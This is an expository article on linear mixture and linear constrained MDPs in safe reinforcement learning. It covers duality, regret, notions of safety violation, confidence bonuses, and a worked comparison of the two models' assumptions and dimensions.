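# Linear mixture and linear constrained MDPs in safe reinforcement learning: assumptions, algorithms and limits

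## What problem do these models address, and what counts as safe?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent learns by trial and error to act well in an unknown environment. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements on the agent's behaviour. For example, a self-driving car must not collide, a treatment plan must not switch drugs too often, and a trading program must stay within the law. The standard model for such requirements is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the agent receives a reward to maximise and a utility whose expected total must reach a threshold. Much of the theory of CMDPs goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph.

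The classical methods work through the environment state by state, which is infeasible when there are too many states to list. To handle such environments, theorists assume that the transition probabilities are linear in known features. In a linear mixture CMDP, the probabilities are a weighted sum of known models, with unknown weights. In a linear CMDP, they are the inner product of known features of the state and action with unknown measures over next states. Under either assumption, the guarantees depend on the number of features, d, not the number of states.

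### Episodes, values and the constraint

An episodic Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states, a set of actions, a fixed number H of steps per episode, transition probabilities $P_h(s'\mid s,a)$ and rewards $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives, for each step h and state s, the probability $\pi_h(a\mid s)$ of each action. A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a utility $g_h(s,a)$, also between 0 and 1.

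For example, a delivery robot makes two deliveries each morning, so H = 2. It starts on a full battery and drives each delivery fast or slow. On a full battery, a fast delivery earns a reward of 1 and a slow one earns 0.4. A fast first delivery leaves the battery low half the time, while a slow one never does. On a low battery, the robot crawls and earns 0.2 whichever speed it chooses. The utility is 1 for a delivery that starts on a full battery and 0 for one that starts on a low battery, so it measures how well the robot protects its energy reserve.

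The value function $V^{\pi}_{r,h}(s)$ is the expected total reward from step h onwards when the robot is in state s and follows π. The Q-function $Q^{\pi}_{r,h}(s,a)$ is the same total when the robot first takes action a and follows π afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

$$Q^{\pi}_{r,h}(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}_{r,h+1}(s'), \qquad V^{\pi}_{r,h}(s) = \sum_a \pi_h(a\mid s)\,Q^{\pi}_{r,h}(s,a),$$

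with a value of zero after the last step. Replacing r by g gives the value functions of the utility. For the robot, driving fast on the second delivery is always at least as good as driving slow, so only the first choice matters. A fast start has a reward value of 1 + 0.5·1 + 0.5·0.2 = 1.6 and a utility value of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A slow start has a reward value of 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and a utility value of 2.

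Without a constraint the robot should start fast. Backward induction finds this answer in any MDP: solve the last step, then the one before it, and pick the best action in each state. The CMDP problem, in the form that Ding, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*, use, is instead

$$\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi}_{r,1}(s_1) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{g,1}(s_1) \ge b .$$

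If b is set to 1.8, a fast start now breaks the constraint, and the best deterministic policy that satisfies it is a slow start, with an expected reward of 1.4. Starting fast with probability 0.4 gives an expected utility of exactly 1.8 and raises the expected reward to 1.48. Backward induction cannot find this mixture because the constraint covers the whole episode, so how much risk the robot can take in one state depends on what it does in all the others. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) and *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) both start from this difficulty and use linear programming.

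### The linear programme and its size

The change of variables that makes this work is the occupancy measure, $q_h(s,a)$, the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. Expected totals are linear in q, since the expected total reward is just $\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)$. The CMDP then becomes

$$\max_{q \ge 0}\; \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,g_h(s,a) \ge b,$$

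$$\sum_a q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a') \;\text{ for } h \ge 2, \qquad \sum_a q_1(s,a) = \Pr(s_1 = s).$$

The second line is conservation of flow, which means that the probability of being in a state equals the probability of arriving there. For the robot's best policy, q is 0.4 for a fast first delivery and 0.6 for a slow one. At the second delivery, q is 0.8 for a full battery and 0.2 for a low one. The reward is 0.4·1 + 0.6·0.4 + 0.8·1 + 0.2·0.2 = 1.48, as before.

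A solution $q$ gives the policy $\pi_h(a\mid s) = q_h(s,a)/\sum_{a'} q_h(s,a')$. Where the denominator is zero, the agent never reaches state $s$ at step $h$, so the policy can choose any action there. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains this case for the discounted version of the problem.

The linear programme has one variable for every combination of state, action and step. With S states, A actions and H steps, Efroni and colleagues count on the order of SAH variables and constraints when the agent plans in a single estimated model. When it also searches over all transition models that fit its data, the count rises to S²AH. A robot on a 100 by 100 grid with 100 battery levels has a million states. With 5 actions and 50 steps, the smaller programme has 250 million variables, and the larger one has a million times more. Linear programming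 therefore solves the problem in principle, but it is close to useless for large state spaces.

### The Lagrangian and the price of safety

The main alternative puts a price on the constraint. The Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,Y) = V^{\pi}_{r,1}(s_1) + Y\left(V^{\pi}_{g,1}(s_1) - b\right), \qquad Y \ge 0,$$

where the dual variable Y is the weight on the utility. For a fixed Y, maximising over π is an ordinary MDP with reward r + Yg, and backward induction works again. Write $D(Y) = \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,Y)$ for the result and $Y^*$ for the weight that minimises it. D(Y) is never below the constrained optimum, because a policy that satisfies the constraint loses nothing when Y multiplies its surplus.

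Strong duality means that $D(Y^*)$ equals the best reward a safe policy can earn. It holds because the value is linear in the occupancy measure and the occupancy measures form a convex set, even though, as Ding and colleagues point out, the value is not a concave function of the policy. For the robot, a fast start scores 1.6 − 0.3Y and a slow start 1.4 + 0.2Y. The larger of the two is smallest at Y = 0.4, where both equal 1.48.

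How large can Y\* be? The usual answer relies on the Slater condition: some policy $\bar\pi$, possibly unknown to the agent, exceeds the threshold by a margin γ > 0. The argument takes one line. Since $D(Y^*)$ is a maximum over policies, it is at least the score of $\bar\pi$:

$$V^{\pi^*}_{r,1}(s_1) = D(Y^*) \;\ge\; V^{\bar\pi}_{r,1}(s_1) + Y^*\left(V^{\bar\pi}_{g,1}(s_1) - b\right) \;\ge\; V^{\bar\pi}_{r,1}(s_1) + Y^*\gamma .$$

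Rearranging gives $Y^* \le (V^{\pi^*}_{r,1}(s_1) - V^{\bar\pi}_{r,1}(s_1))/\gamma$, which is at most H/γ because total rewards lie between 0 and H. An algorithm that knows γ, or a lower bound on it, can therefore keep Y in a bounded interval while it searches. The bound H/γ can be very loose. The robot's slow start has a margin of 0.2, so H/γ is 10, while the first bound is (1.48 − 1.4)/0.2 = 0.4, which equals $Y^*$.

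Ding and colleagues call the Slater condition mild, which is fair as long as γ is not tiny. If b were 2, only the slow start would satisfy the constraint, and it would have no slack. Strong duality would still hold in an example this small, but every Y from 0.4 upwards would minimise D, so the argument above would no longer give a bound.

The example also shows a difficulty with Lagrangian methods. At Y = 0.4 the fast and slow starts tie, so knowing the right weight is not enough to determine the right mixture of the two. If Y is slightly lower, the best response is always to start fast, which is unsafe, and if it is slightly higher, the best response is always to start slow, which is safer than necessary. A method that keeps adjusting Y therefore tends to switch back and forth between the two.

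### Regret and four notions of safety

A learning agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it plays a sequence of policies $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K$ over K episodes and improves them as data comes in. Its regret is the reward it loses against the best safe policy π\*:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{\pi^*}_{r,1}(s_1) - V^{\pi^k}_{r,1}(s_1)\right).$$

Regret that grows more slowly than K, typically like √K, means that the average loss per episode goes to zero. Regret in a single episode can be negative, because a policy can earn more than the benchmark by breaking the constraint. For example, a robot that always starts fast breaks the constraint and earns 1.6, compared with the benchmark's 1.48. Regret is therefore meaningless on its own in a CMDP, so each guarantee also includes some notion of safety.

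Four definitions of safety are in common use. The table lists them from weakest to strictest and applies each to a run of 100 episodes in which the policy's expected utility alternates between 0.1 above the threshold and 0.1 below it.

| Notion | Definition | The alternating run |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative violation | $\left[\sum_k (b - V^{\pi^k}_{g,1}(s_1))\right]_+$ | 0 |
| Hard violation | $\sum_k \left[b - V^{\pi^k}_{g,1}(s_1)\right]_+$ | 50 × 0.1 = 5 |
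| Episode-wise safety | With high probability, $V^{\pi^k}_{g,1}(s_1) \ge b$ for every k | Fails in 50 episodes |
| Instantaneous constraint | $g_h(s_h^k,a_h^k) \ge c$ at every step of every episode | No guarantee possible if c ≥ b/H |

Here $[x]_+$ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The first two rows differ only in whether it applies to the total or to each episode. Cumulative violation can be zero even if the policy is unsafe in every second episode, because safer episodes can offset the unsafe ones. A bound on hard violation rules this out, because if the hard violation is at most C√K, then at most C√K/ε episodes can fall short by more than ε.

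Efroni and colleagues drew attention to the gap, which they call error cancellation. They could bound the hard violation of their linear-programming algorithms but only the cumulative violation of their less computationally demanding Lagrangian ones, and they left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) gave the first positive answer for an efficient primal-dual method, one that updates the policy and Y together, in CMDPs with finitely many states. They trace the cancellations to the swinging described above and add a regularisation term to damp it. In their experiments on simple environments, their method achieved sublinear hard violation and the unregularised methods did not, so the cancellations are not an artefact of loose proofs.

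Episode-wise safety means zero hard violation, with high probability over the whole run. The guarantee concerns expectations, so the battery can still run low on a given morning. The robot's best policy satisfies it even though the second delivery starts on a low battery one morning in five.

An instantaneous constraint applies at every step. Requiring c to be at least b/H each time guarantees a total of at least b, so this is one of the stricter kinds of constraint. For the robot, a minimum of 0.9 per step would rule out a fast start and reduce reward by 0.08. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, argue that such constraints can be too conservative. A drone, for example, can tolerate a short burst of high energy use but not a fully drained battery. This argument depends on the application, though, and a per-step constraint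 seems natural for collisions.

### Estimates, ellipsoids and bonuses

To satisfy any of these notions the agent must know how far to trust its estimates. In the linear models the basic tool is ridge regression. Suppose that the agent observes feature vectors $x_i$ in d dimensions, of length at most 1, and noisy responses $y_i = \langle x_i,\theta^*\rangle + \eta_i$, where θ\* is unknown. Before round k it computes

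$$\Lambda_k = \rho I + \sum_{i<k} x_i x_i^\top, \qquad \hat\theta_k = \Lambda_k^{-1}\sum_{i<k} x_i y_i .$$

The matrix $\Lambda_k$ records how much data the agent has in each direction, and the small constant ρ > 0 keeps it invertible. Write $\|x\|_M = \sqrt{x^\top M x}$. The confidence ellipsoid is the set of all θ with $\|\theta - \hat\theta_k\|_{\Lambda_k} \le C$. It is narrow in directions with plenty of data and wide in the others. If θ\* lies inside it, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the error of any prediction:

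$$|\langle x,\hat\theta_k - \theta^*\rangle| \;\le\; \|x\|_{\Lambda_k^{-1}}\,\|\hat\theta_k-\theta^*\|_{\Lambda_k} \;\le\; C\,\|x\|_{\Lambda_k^{-1}} .$$

The right-hand side is the bonus. Suppose x is a coordinate direction that the agent has tried n times, and every other direction it has tried is orthogonal to x. The bonus is then C/√(ρ+n), which shrinks at about the same rate as the error in an average of n samples. Adding the bonus to the reward estimate gives an optimistic value, which leads the agent to explore what it has not yet tried. Subtracting the bonus from the utility estimate gives a pessimistic value, and a policy that meets the constraint on this value also meets it on the true value.

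What C makes this valid? The textbook ellipsoid of classical statistics does not apply, because it assumes fixed features, and here the agent picks each $x_i$ in the light of earlier results. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) sets out this failure and repairs it with bounds that hold at all times at once. The version on which most of the bandit and reinforcement learning literature draws comes from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*. They consider the accumulated noise $S_k = \sum_{i<k}\eta_i x_i$ and show that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all k together,

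$$\|S_k\|^2_{\Lambda_k^{-1}} \le 2R^2\log\left(\frac{\det(\Lambda_k)^{1/2}\det(\rho I)^{-1/2}}{\delta}\right),$$

where R is the scale of the noise. The proof builds an exponential function of the noise whose mean never exceeds 1, averages it over a Gaussian choice of directions, and applies Markov's inequality. A stopping-time argument extends the result from one round to all of them. Since $\hat\theta_k - \theta^* = \Lambda_k^{-1}(S_k - \rho\theta^*)$, a bound on $S_k$ is a bound on the error of the estimate. With ρ = 1, Kitamura and colleagues use $C = B + R\sqrt{d\ln(4K/\delta)}$, where B bounds the length of θ\*. The factor √d is the price of being right in every direction at once.

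It remains to show that the bonuses shrink. They need not shrink in every round, because a new direction always brings a large one. The elliptical potential lemma shows that they shrink on average. Adding one observation changes the determinant by a known factor,

$$\det(\Lambda_{k+1}) = \det(\Lambda_k)\left(1 + \|x_k\|^2_{\Lambda_k^{-1}}\right),$$

so each round of high uncertainty inflates the determinant. But the features have length at most 1, so the eigenvalues of Λ sum to at most dρ + K after K rounds, and the determinant cannot exceed (ρ + K/d)^d. There is only so much surprise to go round. Taking logarithms, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues obtain

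$$\sum_{k=1}^K \min\left(1,\|x_k\|^2_{\Lambda_k^{-1}}\right) \le 2d\log\left(1+\frac{K}{d\rho}\right).$$

If ρ ≥ 1, Cauchy–Schwarz then bounds the sum of the unsquared norms by $\sqrt{2dK\log(1+K/(d\rho))}$. With d = 10 and ρ = 1, the average norm is at most about 0.30 for K = 1,000 rounds and about 0.04 for K = 100,000.

An optimistic agent picks the policy with the highest optimistic value, which is at least the true value of the best policy, so its loss in a round is at most twice the bonus of the policy it picks. Summing over K rounds gives a regret of order C√(dK), up to logarithms, which is the source of the √K in regret bounds. With a constraint, a pessimistic test on the utility may exclude the best policy, and the highest optimistic value among the remaining policies may then be lower than the best policy's true value.

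Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020), in *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*, obtain the same √(dK log K) rate by following the eigenvalues of Λ instead of its determinant. The rate cannot improve much, since Li, Wang and Zhou (2019), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits*, construct a one-dimensional sequence on which the sum grows like √(K log K). They note that this limits a method of proof and is not a lower bound on regret.

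Safety sometimes requires knowing how often the bonus can be large, not just its average. *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (2022) gives a counting version of the lemma. However long the run, the number of rounds with $\|x_k\|^2_{\Lambda_k^{-1}} > 1$ is at most $(2d/\log 2)\log(1 + 1/(\rho\log 2))$, which gives at most 143 rounds for d = 10 and ρ = 0.01. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) extends the lemma to a form that stays useful when the starting matrix is nearly zero.

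### Why the first episodes are a problem

All of these bounds concern an agent that already has data. In the first episode the agent has none, and without prior information about safety, no algorithm can guarantee that its first policy is safe. Suppose there is a second town where the robot's two speeds have the opposite effects, so that a slow first delivery leaves the battery low half of the time, perhaps because the slow route is hilly, and a fast one never does. With b = 1.8, the robot must start fast with probability at most 0.4 to be safe in the first town and at least 0.6 to be safe in the second. If it does not know which town it is in, any probability it chooses is unsafe in at least one of them. An even split minimizes the worst-case shortfall, which is 0.05 in both towns.

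Pessimism does not help here because, before any data arrives, the robot must assume that the battery will always be low at the second delivery. That gives a utility of 1, so no policy meets the threshold of 1.8. Kitamura and colleagues note that, more generally, the pessimistic constraint may have no solution early in learning. They assume that the agent starts with a known safe policy, which it can deploy in the meantime. Ding and colleagues do not assume a known safe policy. Because the agent learns about utility only after committing to a policy, they allow the agent to violate the constraint and bound the cumulative violation.

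## What does each model assume, and is either more general?

The robot at the end of the last section could not act safely because it did not know which of two towns it was in, but it did know how the battery behaves in each. A linear mixture CMDP uses this kind of knowledge. A linear CMDP suits an agent that lacks it but knows which state-action pairs behave alike.

### The linear mixture CMDP

Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards*, define a linear mixture CMDP as one whose transition probabilities at every step h have the form

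$$P_h(s'\mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s'\mid s,a),\theta_h\rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\theta_{h,i}\,\phi_i(s'\mid s,a).$$

The agent knows the feature map φ, which lists d numbers for each combination of state, action and next state. It does not know the weight vectors $\theta_h$. For any function V of the state, write

$$\phi_V(s,a) = \sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

If feature i is a probability model, entry i of $\phi_V(s,a)$ is the average of V over the next states that model i predicts. The definition requires $\|\theta_h\|_2\le B$ for some constant B, and $\|\phi_V(s,a)\|_2\le 1$ whenever V is between 0 and 1. The second condition fixes the scale of the features, so that B limits the size of the weights. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses the same form of definition for MDPs without a constraint. Ding and colleagues instead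 allow $\|\theta_h\|_2$ to be up to √d, and $\|\phi_V(s,a)\|_2$ to be up to √d·H when V is between 0 and H. Dividing their features by √d and multiplying the weights by √d gives the first definition with B = d.

For example, suppose the robot's company sends it to the first town on an unknown share w of mornings and to the second town on the rest. Then φ lists the two towns' transition probabilities and θ = (w, 1 − w), so w alone determines every policy's reward and safety. A fast start leaves the battery low with probability 0.5w, and a slow start with probability 0.5(1 − w). If w is 0.75, these probabilities are 0.375 and 0.125, and under the threshold of 1.8 the robot can start fast with probability at most 0.3.

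*Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling* (2022) describes the general case as a set of base models with unknown non-negative weights that sum to one. Known simulators can serve as the base models, but mixing them does not interpolate their settings. Suppose a robot stops in 4 metres in a dry-road simulator and in 10 metres in an icy one. An even mixture stops in 4 metres half the time and 10 metres the other half, but never in 7, so it is a poor model of a damp road.

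The weights can vary with the state and action if the form of that dependence is known. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Feature Mapping* (Zhou, He and Gu, 2020) includes the case where each base model's weight is an unknown linear function of known features of the state and action. For example, two simulators and three types of road give a linear mixture with d = 2 × 3 = 6.

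The features need not be probabilities either. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression* (Ayoub, Jia and colleagues, 2020) allows signed measures, which can put negative amounts on some next states. One of its examples is a queueing network with unknown arrival and processing rates, where the transition probabilities over a short time step are nearly linear in the rates. If jobs arrive at a queue at rate λ, then over a time step Δt a probability of about λΔt shifts from the current state to the state with one more job in that queue. The feature for this rate is +1 on the new state and −1 on the current one, with weight λΔt. One further feature, with weight 1, represents staying in the current state. A network of 20 queues, each with its own arrival and processing rate, needs 41 features, whereas it has 11²⁰ states if each queue holds up to 10 jobs.

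These assumptions do not restrict the reward or the utility. For both, Ding and colleagues use a second known feature map ψ(s,a) with $d_2$ entries. They assume that $r_h(s,a)=\langle\psi(s,a),\theta_{r,h}\rangle$ and $g_h(s,a)=\langle\psi(s,a),\theta_{g,h}\rangle$ for unknown vectors of length at most $\sqrt{d_2}$. The d in their bounds is at least as large as the dimension of either map. Yu and colleagues avoid a second map by assuming that the agent knows the utility function and sees the whole reward function after each episode.

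The Bellman equation then gives the Q-function of a policy π as

$$Q^{\pi}_{r,h}(s,a) = \langle\psi(s,a),\theta_{r,h}\rangle + \langle\phi_V(s,a),\theta_h\rangle,\qquad V = V^{\pi}_{r,h+1}.$$

The vector $\phi_V$ depends on V, so it differs between policies and, for the same policy, between reward and utility. So in general, the Q-functions are not linear in any fixed set of d features.

### The linear CMDP

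The linear CMDP extends the linear MDP of Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, by adding a utility. At every step h,

$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_h(s')\rangle,\quad r_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_{r,h}\rangle,\quad g_h(s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_{g,h}\rangle.$$

The agent knows φ(s,a), a vector of d numbers for each state and action, but not $\mu_h$, a list of d signed measures over next states. Most papers also treat the vectors $\theta_{r,h}$ and $\theta_{g,h}$ as unknown, though for simplicity Kitamura and colleagues assume they are known.

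For example, suppose a robot works in a city with 1,000 addresses, and its state is its current address. Its action is to choose a depot. The depot gives it a random order, and the robot drives to the customer, whose address is the next state. The designer knows that 70% of one depot's orders are for the pharmacy and 30% are for the bakery, so φ = (0.7, 0.3) when the robot chooses that depot. Nobody knows how pharmacy customers and bakery customers are distributed over the addresses, and these two unknown distributions are $\mu^1$ and $\mu^2$. The dimension d is 2 however many addresses the city has. This is an example of what Jin and colleagues call a simplex feature space, where each φ(s,a) is a vector of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and each measure can be any probability distribution.

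The most important consequence of the definition concerns the Q-function. Putting the three equations into the Bellman equation gives

$$Q^{\pi}_{g,h}(s,a)=\Big\langle\phi(s,a),\;\theta_{g,h}+\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')\,V^{\pi}_{g,h+1}(s')\Big\rangle,$$

and likewise for the reward. The vector on the right depends on the policy, but the features do not. Every policy's Q-function is therefore linear in φ, even if the policy itself is a complicated function of the state. A CMDP algorithm needs this for more than the optimal policy, because it has to evaluate the utility of policies that aim at something else. A weighted sum r + Yg, as in the Lagrangian, is also linear in φ, so its Q-functions are too.

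Jin and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Suppose there are finitely many states, and every state has two actions with different features. If the Bellman equation turns every linear function into a linear function, whatever the policy, then the transition probabilities must be linear in φ. The proof compares two policies that differ only in one state $s_0$. Applying the Bellman equation to a suitable linear function under each policy gives two results whose difference is exactly $P_h(s_0\mid s,a)$. Both results are linear in φ, so this probability is too, and the same argument works for every $s_0$. An assumption on the reward and utility alone is therefore not enough to keep all these functions linear.

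All versions of the norm conditions require $\|\phi(s,a)\|_2\le 1$ and limit the unknown vectors to a length of √d, but they bound the measures differently. Jin and colleagues bound the length of $\mu_h(\mathcal S)$, the vector of total masses. Taken literally, this is too weak for signed measures. A measure that puts 100 on one state and −100 on another has a total mass of 0, but it can still contribute 100 to a Q-function's weight vector when V is between 0 and 1. Kitamura and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring $\|\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')V(s')\|_2\le\sqrt d$ for every V between −1 and 1. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, take absolute values before adding up the masses, which is slightly stricter. Under either of these stricter conditions, the weight vector of any Q-function has a length of at most 2H√d.

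The feature vectors must also all lie in one hyperplane that misses the origin, because probabilities sum to one and so $\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_h(\mathcal S)\rangle = 1$ for every state and action. This means no state-action pair can have the feature vector 0 or exactly twice the feature vector of another pair. The same equation makes the constant 1 a linear function of φ, so if a cost c is linear in φ, the utility 1 − c is linear too.

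Using one feature map for everything looks restrictive. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) lists it as the usual assumption in work on CMDPs with linear function approximation. In the example, this assumption means that the expected utility of a choice can depend only on the shares of pharmacy and bakery orders. A utility of 1 away from schools and 0 near them would violate it, because that utility depends on the address, which φ leaves out.

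The remedy is to append the missing features. Suppose the reward and utility are linear in a second map ψ with $d_2$ entries and length at most 1. The combined map

$$\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{d+d_2}}\;\phi,\;\sqrt{\tfrac{d_2}{d+d_2}}\;\psi\right)$$

again has length at most 1. The measures for the new entries are zero, and the old ones grow by a factor of $\sqrt{(d+d_2)/d}$, which keeps them within the new limit of $\sqrt{d+d_2}$. The same holds for the reward and utility vectors. The shared map therefore excludes nothing, but every feature that only the utility needs raises d for the whole problem.

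The two definitions compare as follows.

| | Linear mixture CMDP | Linear CMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Known | $\phi(s'\mid s,a)$ | $\phi(s,a)$ |
| Unknown dynamics | d weights per step | d measures over next states per step |
| Reward and utility | Known, or linear in a separate map ψ(s,a) | Linear in the same φ(s,a) |
| Typical norm conditions | $\lVert\theta_h\rVert\le B$; $\lVert\phi_V\rVert\le 1$ for V in [0,1] | $\lVert\phi\rVert\le 1$; measures and vectors at most √d |
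| Q-function of a policy | Linear in ψ and $\phi_V$, which changes with V | Linear in φ |

### Neither model contains the other

Ding and colleagues, citing Zhou and colleagues, write that neither model implies the other. Zhou and colleagues support this with a remark containing two examples, not with a theorem. The conclusion is right, but both examples need a little more argument.

Any single environment is a linear mixture with d = 1 if the true P is the only feature, with weight 1. If the environment has finitely many states, it also has linear dynamics with one feature per state, taking φ(s,a) to be the true probabilities of all next states. Neither construction is useful, because the agent would have to know P already. It is therefore better to treat a feature map as representing all the environments that fit it. One model is then more general than the other only if its feature maps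 can cover the same sets of environments as the other's, using a finite number of features.

Zhou and colleagues' first example is a linear MDP with positive features that sum to one and unknown measures, like the depots above. They say it fits only the linear model. The claim depends on the measures being unknown, because the products $\phi_i(s,a)\mu_i(s')$ could otherwise serve as mixture features. The claim also requires infinitely many states. The unknown measures can then have infinitely many degrees of freedom, as Jin and colleagues point out. A mixture model has only d unknown weights per step, so no finite d covers every possibility.

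The second example is meant to show the reverse, a linear mixture MDP that is not a linear MDP. The state s is a real number, the action a is any real number except zero, and the next state s' follows a mixture of d normal distributions with unknown weights, known centres s + 1, …, s + d and standard deviation |a|. This is a linear mixture by construction. Zhou and colleagues say that it is not a linear MDP because the individual densities do not factor into a function of (s,a) times a function of s'. This argument is incomplete, because a sum of several such products might still equal the densities.

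Counting linearly independent next-state distributions closes the gap. In a linear MDP with n features, every next-state distribution is a linear combination of the same n measures, so at most n of these distributions can be linearly independent. For a fixed action, n + 1 different states give the same mixture, each shifted by a different amount. Far enough to the right, the mixture with the largest shift is bigger than any fixed multiple of the others, so it cannot be a linear combination of them. Removing it and repeating the argument shows that all n + 1 are linearly independent, so no finite number of features is enough.

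The two models overlap. Suppose the designer of a linear MDP also knows $d_2$ features ν(s') of the next state, such that $P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top M\,\nu(s')$ for an unknown matrix M. Multiplying this out gives a linear mixture whose features are the products $\phi_i(s,a)\nu_j(s')$ and whose weights are the entries of M, so the mixture dimension is the product of the two feature counts. Ayoub and colleagues treat this as a special case of their model, and *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) builds the same mixture with a Kronecker product. In the depot example, if each customer distribution were an unknown blend of five known address patterns, the mixture would need 2 × 5 = 10 features.

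### One environment in both models

With finitely many states, each model can represent any environment the other can, but it may need a larger d. Consider an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions, leaving aside the features for reward and utility for now. Suppose first that the designer has two simulators, $P_1$ and $P_2$, and that the true dynamics are a mix of the two with unknown weights. A linear mixture MDP represents these dynamics with d = 2.

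In a linear CMDP, the transition probabilities form a matrix with 10,000 rows, one per state-action pair, and 1,000 columns, one per next state. The definition writes this matrix as a product of a 10,000 × d matrix and a d × 1,000 matrix, so d is at least its rank, which can be as high as 1,000. Even a map with this many features would depend on the unknown weights. A map that works for every weighting is

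$$\phi(s,a)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(P_1(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P_2(\cdot\mid s,a)\big),$$

which stacks the two simulators' rows into a vector of 2,000 numbers. The unknown weights then go into the measures. Such a map has to span the columns of both simulators, so it can rarely be much smaller unless the simulators have special structure. In general it needs 1,999 features, the one saving coming from the fact that the rows of both simulators sum to one.

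This construction still satisfies the norm bounds. Each simulator's row has length at most 1, so the factor 1/√2 keeps φ within its limit. The total masses of the measures form a vector whose entries are √2 times the two weights, each repeated 1,000 times. Since the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the vector's length is at most √2,000, which is the permitted √d. If the agent knows the reward and utility functions, appending them as two more features, with the scaling given earlier, makes d = 2,002.

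The rank is often high because of actions that leave the state unchanged. If the robot has such an action, the rows for that action form the identity matrix, which has rank 1,000, so the linear CMDP needs at least 1,000 features whatever the other nine actions do. The same is true if every state has some action that leaves it unchanged with probability greater than one half, because the corresponding rows are still linearly independent. This matters for safety because waiting is often the cautious choice. An emergency stop that takes the robot from any state to a single "stopped" state adds at most one feature, because all its rows are the same.

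Suppose instead that the environment is a linear CMDP with d = 2 and unknown measures, like the depots with their 1,000 addresses. To write it as a mixture, the designer needs one feature for each combination of an entry i of φ and a possible next state x. The feature equals $\phi_i(s,a)$ if s' = x and 0 otherwise, and its unknown weight is $\mu^i(x)$. That makes 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 features, and again the number can hardly be reduced. Two unknown distributions over 1,000 states have 1,998 free probabilities. A mixture with d features has at most d − 1 free weights, because the probabilities must sum to one, so the designer needs at least 1,999 features.

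The norms are less convenient in this direction. For V between 0 and 1, $\phi_V$ can be as long as √1,000, or about 32, while the weights have length at most √2. Both are within the limits of Ding and colleagues, which are now √2,000, or about 45. Yu and colleagues limit $\phi_V$ to length 1, so the features must be divided by about 32, and B rises to about 45. This increase has little effect, because B enters their bonus multiplied by the square root of a regularisation constant, and setting that constant to 1/B² leaves B only inside a logarithm. The main drawback of the conversion is the larger d.

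### Why d in one bound is not d in the other

A tabular CMDP, one with finitely many states and no known structure, fits both models, but its dimension d is much larger as a linear mixture. As a linear CMDP it needs one feature per state-action pair, so d = SA. The vector φ(s,a) is 1 in the entry for (s,a) and 0 elsewhere, and the measure for that entry is the unknown distribution $P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)$. As a linear mixture it needs one feature for every combination of state, action and next state, so d = S²A, and the weights are the transition probabilities. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, d is 10,000 as a linear CMDP and 10 million as a linear mixture. Jin and colleagues give the construction with d = SA, and Zhou and colleagues give the one with d = S²A, which *Learning Stochastic Shortest Path with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) repeats.

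Comparing bounds from the two models as if d meant the same thing is therefore misleading. In the table of Yu and colleagues' mixture paper, the bounds on regret and cumulative violation for fixed rewards grow like d for Ding and colleagues' linear mixture algorithm and like $d^{1.5}$ for a linear CMDP algorithm. The mixture model looks easier by a factor of √d if d is treated as the same in both. The table below substitutes the dimensions for the environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions, again leaving out features for reward and utility.

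| What the designer knows | d as a mixture | d as a linear CMDP | Mixture factor, d | Linear factor, $d^{1.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (tabular) | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Two simulators, not their weights | 2 | 2,000 | 2 | about 89,000 |
| Shares of two outcome distributions, not the distributions | 2,000 | 2 | 2,000 | about 2.8 |

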